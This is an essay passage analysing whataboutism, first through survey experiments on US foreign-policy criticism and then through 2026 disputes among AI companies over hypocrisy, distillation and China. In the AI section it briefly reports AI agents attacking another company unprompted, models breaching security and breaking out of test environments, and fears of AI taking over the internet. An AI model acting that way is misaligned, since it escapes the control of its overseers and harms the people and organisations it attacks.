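The largest experiments on whataboutism concern American foreign policy. *Appendix of Diplomacy of Whataboutism and U.S. Foreign Policy Attitudes* (Chow and Levin, 2024) gives the wording of two surveys, of 2,452 US adults in 2021 and 3,200 in January 2022. Everyone in the first survey read two scenarios set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gives $60 million to a candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, it holds refugees in overcrowded detention centres, amid reports of violence by guards, and plans to deport them all, including unaccompanied children. In both, the United States condemns the conduct and threatens punishment. The researchers chose Russia, Turkey or Germany at random as the foreign government.

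The accused government then declined to comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of double standards. The accusation came in three versions:

- **Recent and similar:** American interference in at least 23 elections since 2000, or the detention and deportation of migrants at the Mexican border.
- **Older and similar:** interference in at least 23 elections between 1946 and 1959, or the internment of Japanese Americans and the return of Jewish refugees to Nazi Germany.
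- **Unrelated:** the torture of suspected terrorists at Guantánamo and elsewhere.

All three versions reduced approval of the US government's behavior, and two also reduced support for economic sanctions. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with "no comment".

| American misdeed | Approval of US conduct | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | −18 | −10 |
| Older and similar | −13 | −9 |
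| Unrelated | −7 | No significant change |

As in the climate studies, opinion of the speaker fell more than support for the policy. Neither question measured how wrong respondents thought the foreign government's conduct was. A small pretest with 425 people came closer by measuring whether they thought American criticism was justified. Respondents who read a reply citing a recent, similar misdeed were less likely to see the United States as morally superior than those who read one citing an old or unrelated misdeed, but the choice of misdeed made no difference to whether they thought the criticism was justified. Because everyone in the pretest read some whataboutist reply, it can't show what effect whataboutism has compared with no reply.

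Chow and Levin also asked respondents whether the criticism reflected a genuine American commitment to democracy or human rights. Doubts about this accounted for nearly 32% of the fall in approval. Doubts that the United States was the right country to police others accounted for 12%, and a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent accounted for 5%. These shares depend on statistical assumptions that the experiment couldn't test, but respondents' own explanations, such as "Pot calling the kettle black," are consistent with these results.

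The researchers were surprised that it hardly mattered which country made the charge. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia cited a recent, similar misdeed and by 22 when Germany did, although Americans viewed Germany much more favourably. The drop was smaller for Turkey, mainly in the refugee scenario, perhaps because respondents already knew about its role in the Syrian refugee crisis. The country may have mattered so little largely because every whataboutist reply came with a statement that "experienced independent factcheckers" had confirmed it, which removed the best reason for trusting Germany over Russia. Chow and Levin included the statement because they take whataboutism to rely on true facts that the other side doesn't contest. When people do contest the facts, as they often do in real disputes, the accuser's reputation may matter more.

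Similarity and recency also affect whether a comparison is relevant, so the respondents were reacting in part to something that should matter. But their reactions didn't match relevance perfectly. Replies citing old misdeeds cut approval by 13 points across the two scenarios, even though in another pretest only 11% of respondents said American election interference in the 1940s was still relevant, and 17% said so of the 1950s. Pretest respondents also rated torture about as similar to election interference as America's own election interference was, so the contrast between "similar" and "unrelated" was probably clearer to the researchers than to the public.

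The scenarios were invented, all the respondents were American, and they answered straight after reading. The surveys therefore don't show how long the effect lasts, or whether it would occur in a country whose citizens already think less of their government's moral record.

If whataboutism blunts criticism, it may also encourage the conduct being criticised. Eliaz and Spiegler (2026), in *Whataboutism*, model two rival camps whose members enjoy insulting the other side but fear condemnation. Members can deflect the other camp's criticism by citing similar misconduct that the critics did not condemn in their own camp. In the model, this makes offensive speech worse, and norms of civility can collapse entirely in polarised societies. This is a mathematical result about an imagined society, and it assumes that the deflection works.

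### Which answers work?

Chow and Levin's second survey included American responses to a charge based on a recent, similar misdeed. In one version, a spokesperson dismissed the comparison as an irrelevant distraction. In another, the spokesperson admitted the fault and said the government had dealt with it. In a third, the spokesperson defended the American record, saying in the election scenario that American interference had promoted democracy and in the refugee scenario that the United States had resettled more than 3.3 million refugees since 1975.

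None of these answers made a significant difference in the election scenario. In the refugee scenario, citing the resettlement record reduced the damage to approval by 8 points, and admitting the fault reduced it by 11. Both also restored much of the support for sanctions. Dismissing the charge didn't help in either scenario, although it is the answer one would expect from a logic textbook. It doesn't answer the charge of insincerity, and doubts about sincerity had done the most damage in the first survey.

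Chow and Levin suggest that Americans may trust their government more on human rights than on election interference. Another possible explanation is the spokesperson's wording. On refugees, the spokesperson said the government had investigated complaints and acted to improve conditions, but on elections mentioned only a policy review and a commitment to democratic values, which is easier to dismiss as talk.

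Attari and colleagues found that changed behaviour restores trust. In a survey of 1,772 people, some read that the climate researcher used to consume far more energy than average at home but had since moved to a smaller house and put solar panels on the roof. They rated him about as credible as a researcher with a small footprint. Smaller changes worked nearly as well: keeping the large house but installing efficient light bulbs and turning down the thermostat.

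## What do charges of hypocrisy show in disputes about AI?

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said that their industry was moving too fast, but they kept building. Their position was much like that of the climate researcher with the large house, except that their companies were also selling the technology.

### Warning and building

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the first stage of training a large model. In a thread on X, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade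 above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined in, calling on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that weekend. In a post quoted in ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), he wrote that pacing didn't mean stopping, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be."

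The obvious retort is "then why are you building it?" When Altman repeated his worries in late November, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, made the point sarcastically by wishing that someone could do something about it. Like "You smoke", the retort leaves its conclusion unstated, and the critics who have stated one disagree about what it is.

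The charge of hypocrisy is hardest to answer when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a technology able to end civilisation sounds very valuable, and that both companies were looking to sell shares to the public. He thinks the warnings work as advertising "intentional or not", so proof that Amodei is terrified wouldn't refute him. His argument also doesn't show that the danger is any smaller, and he grants that the risks can be real.

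Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that AI companies want the public to believe in the danger so that they can enrich themselves. In an interview with Goodman (2026), published as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the warnings "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

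In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the harms people already know about, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. This is itself a "what about" question, and a fair one if the warnings take up time that legislators would otherwise spend on other problems. But legislators can deal with both, as they can with vaping and guns, and the warnings may have come when they did because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed in July and August that their models had got past other organisations' security. Lennard also mentions that AI stocks fell during the week of warnings, which makes it harder to claim that the warnings were meant to impress investors.

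### Would a sincere person build it?

The companies' main reply, the race argument, is that refusing to build a dangerous technology would only leave it to less careful rivals. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead in developing AI. Coxon rejects the argument but agrees that his former colleagues believe it. He wrote that people at Anthropic think no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves.

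A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, uses illustrative numbers to consider whether Anthropic should stand aside. In this example, things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly and 60% of the time if someone else does. If rivals are certain to build it anyway, standing aside lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%.

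The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". Suppose that the world is safe from superintelligence if nobody builds it, and that rivals build it with probability *r* when Anthropic stands aside. If Anthropic does stand aside, the chance of things going well is 1 − 0.4*r*, which exceeds 80% whenever *r* is below one half. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic would win the race. If it has only an even chance of winning, building gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, against 60% for standing aside when rivals are certain to build. That advantage disappears if the extra competitor makes everyone hurry and this lowers each company's odds of a good outcome by ten points.

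In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks Anthropic more than makes up for this by showing that careful practices are possible and pushing rivals to copy them. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop".

Nobody has measured the quantities in this calculation, so two people who both believe the warning can reach opposite decisions, as when Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Building is therefore weak evidence of insincerity, though its strength depends on how many sincere people the race argument would persuade. Suppose an observer is initially 50% confident that an executive means what he says, and that every insincere executive would keep building. If nine in ten sincere executives would also keep building, that confidence should drop only to 47%. If three in ten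 would, it should drop to 23%.

Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private, which is further evidence that the fears are sincere. If they were a sales pitch, they would be expressed more strongly in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also reports that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened over months of conversations, although people talking to journalists know they have an audience.

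### What conduct would say more?

Conduct is better evidence of sincerity when someone who was only advertising would be unlikely to do it. Asking everyone to slow down together may not be strong evidence by that standard. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a company in the lead might be glad to see everyone's position frozen. Calls for binding rules are stronger evidence if the rules would hurt the company proposing them and its lobbyists support those rules when a bill comes up.

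In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores says tech companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Days later, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors". The two positions are compatible if OpenAI objects only to a patchwork of state laws, and Altman said it would welcome a federal framework. It will be easier to judge whether that is the real objection when there is a federal bill with compulsory audits.

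Both companies have also made sacrifices. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and that OpenAI said it would match this. OpenAI paused training after one of its models broke out of its test environment, although a company that cared only about money might do the same after such an accident. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Another LessWrong reader wondered whether this was "safety-washing". The reader suggested that the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and had other uses for its computers anyway, which evaluators with real access could check.

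Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and acknowledged that he had called for 60. If he meant the 60 days as a rule for everyone, he is no more a hypocrite than Aikin's train passenger. The difference does show how much of that delay Anthropic will accept alone.

Individuals can give stronger evidence than companies. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic went public. The question is rude but reasonable, because giving up the money would be much stronger evidence than offering to.

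The retort that critics are building AI themselves has no force against people who don't build it. Coxon has left the industry. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June and says many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, quit Google in 2023 and called a 10% chance of extinction "not unreasonable". Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who run a research institute rather than an AI company, published a book giving the same warning in 2025.

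Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to the assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. He is right that being good at training models doesn't make someone good at forecasting the fate of humanity. Many of these people also know each other and have read the same books, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. These are reasons to ask for their arguments, and they apply equally to insiders who say there is nothing to worry about.

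### If they mean it

If everybody accepted that Amodei and Hubinger are sincere, the two would look worse in one respect. A manufacturer who doesn't know that his product is dangerous may be careless, but one who carries on despite believing it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is knowingly taking that risk with people who never agreed to it. This is Coxon's complaint. He insisted that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt" but still condemned the companies, because he thought such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

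Critics therefore can't fully press both charges against the same person. If Amodei privately thinks AI is harmless, he is misleading the public, but he isn't knowingly gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls the companies' situation "not hypocrisy but a trap", since each believes that stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least. This belief may well explain why they continue, but whether it excuses them depends on the calculation above, including how much each company's own work makes the others hurry.

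None of this shows how large the danger is, which would be the same even if executives had talked it up for investors. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) says there should be a camp for people who think both that the bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone, which are compatible beliefs. The models' behavior is better evidence. The relevant facts include the break-ins of summer 2026 and that people had switched off some safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Even then, as Hinton told the BBC, "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

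### ChatGPT and Autopilot

Companies often respond to each other's criticism with counter-accusations. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and owns the rival chatbot Grok, shared a post linking ChatGPT to nine deaths and told people not to let their loved ones use it. Altman replied on X with several kinds of answer.

Part of Altman's reply addressed the criticism directly. He wrote that almost a billion people use ChatGPT, some of them in a very fragile state, and that it is hard to protect them without making the product useless to everyone else. That defense may be inadequate, but it is about ChatGPT. He also accused Musk of inconsistency for sometimes complaining that ChatGPT was too restrictive and sometimes that it was too lax. That would matter if Musk had meant the same restrictions both times. But a chatbot can be too restrictive about politics and too lax with a suicidal teenager,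 so the two complaints don't have to conflict.

Altman then said that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and hinted that he could say more about Grok. This may damage Musk's standing to blame OpenAI, but it doesn't answer his warning, because a parent deciding whether a child should use ChatGPT learns nothing from Tesla's record. Altman could have used the comparison to make the relevant point that a raw count of deaths linked to either product means little unless we know how many people use it and how many would have died without it. Instead, he used the figure as an accusation, which invited people to judge Autopilot by a raw count.

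### Who stole from whom?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Elon Musk replied that Anthropic was itself "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" and had paid "multi-billion dollar settlements" for it.

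The accusation against Anthropic was partly right but careless with the details. In June 2025 the federal judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. But he did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a permanent library, and he sent that matter to trial. Anthropic settled before the trial, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion. That is an enormous sum, but it was a single settlement of less than $2 billion, and no court had found Anthropic "guilty" of anything.

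Even when stated accurately, the charge has force, because a company that filled a library from pirate sites is badly placed to complain when others take its work without permission. But Musk's reply doesn't address whether the accounts were fraudulent, or Anthropic's further claim that models copied in this way may lack safeguards against misuse. As with the two forced landings, the comparison counts, if anything, against the accused. Musk also competes with Anthropic, so his interest deserves the same suspicion as Anthropic's.

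In September three American security agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation was common practice and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. The ministry's first point appeals to what others do, as Kranzbühler's argument did at Nuremberg. It is true that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic had acknowledged in February. But the complaint was about distilling another company's model without permission, so the ministry would have to show that American companies do that to their rivals too.

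The charge that the United States wants a monopoly concerns its motive. It could want one and still be right about what the Chinese companies did. But an American official who regards training on other people's books as fair use, and training on Claude's answers as theft, has to explain the difference. False accounts and broken terms of service are one possible difference, but American companies' downloads of pirated books make it less clear.

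### "What about China?"

On the day Coxon resigned, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected the idea of a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The comparison is relevant to a proposal that American companies stop on their own, since China's response is part of what the proposal would bring about. It is also a factual claim, and its force depends on how much of the American lead a measure would use up. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead that long, so the argument is much stronger against an indefinite halt than against a delay like Anthropic's.

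Asking "What about China?" is an evasion when the measure would give up little or none of America's lead. Reporting accidents is one such measure. Another is better protection for a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, which would make them harder for a Chinese company to steal. The question also misses the point when the proposal is for a joint agreement. Coxon said he was optimistic about coordination and worried about a global race, so saying that America shouldn't stop alone doesn't answer him. Negotiators can find out whether China would refuse. By November, Amodei was welcoming White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Meanwhile, an official in Beijing could cite Bessent's remark as proof that the Americans won't pause.

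Amodei uses the argument too. He calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he supports export controls that hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic benefits commercially from those controls, so readers have as much reason to want independent evidence of how close China is when Amodei makes the argument as when Bessent does. Amodei does, however, propose slowing down despite competition from China. Altman also limited the argument, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

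### Admitting the fault first

Rivals can criticise each other without falling into this pattern. In July 2025 Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report on its safety testing, and TechCrunch reported objections from researchers at two competitors. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said he had been reluctant to post because he worked for a rival, then called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless, but conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own release practices. He said those companies at least made some attempt to test their models before release and document the results.

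xAI had material for a "you too". OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and Google had been late with one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Marks's admission took much of the sting out of that reply in advance, and people tend to be easier on critics who own up to a fault. It also narrowed the dispute to something anyone could check. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered on those terms, saying that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. That met the suspicion that xAI had done no testing, but it still hadn't published the results.
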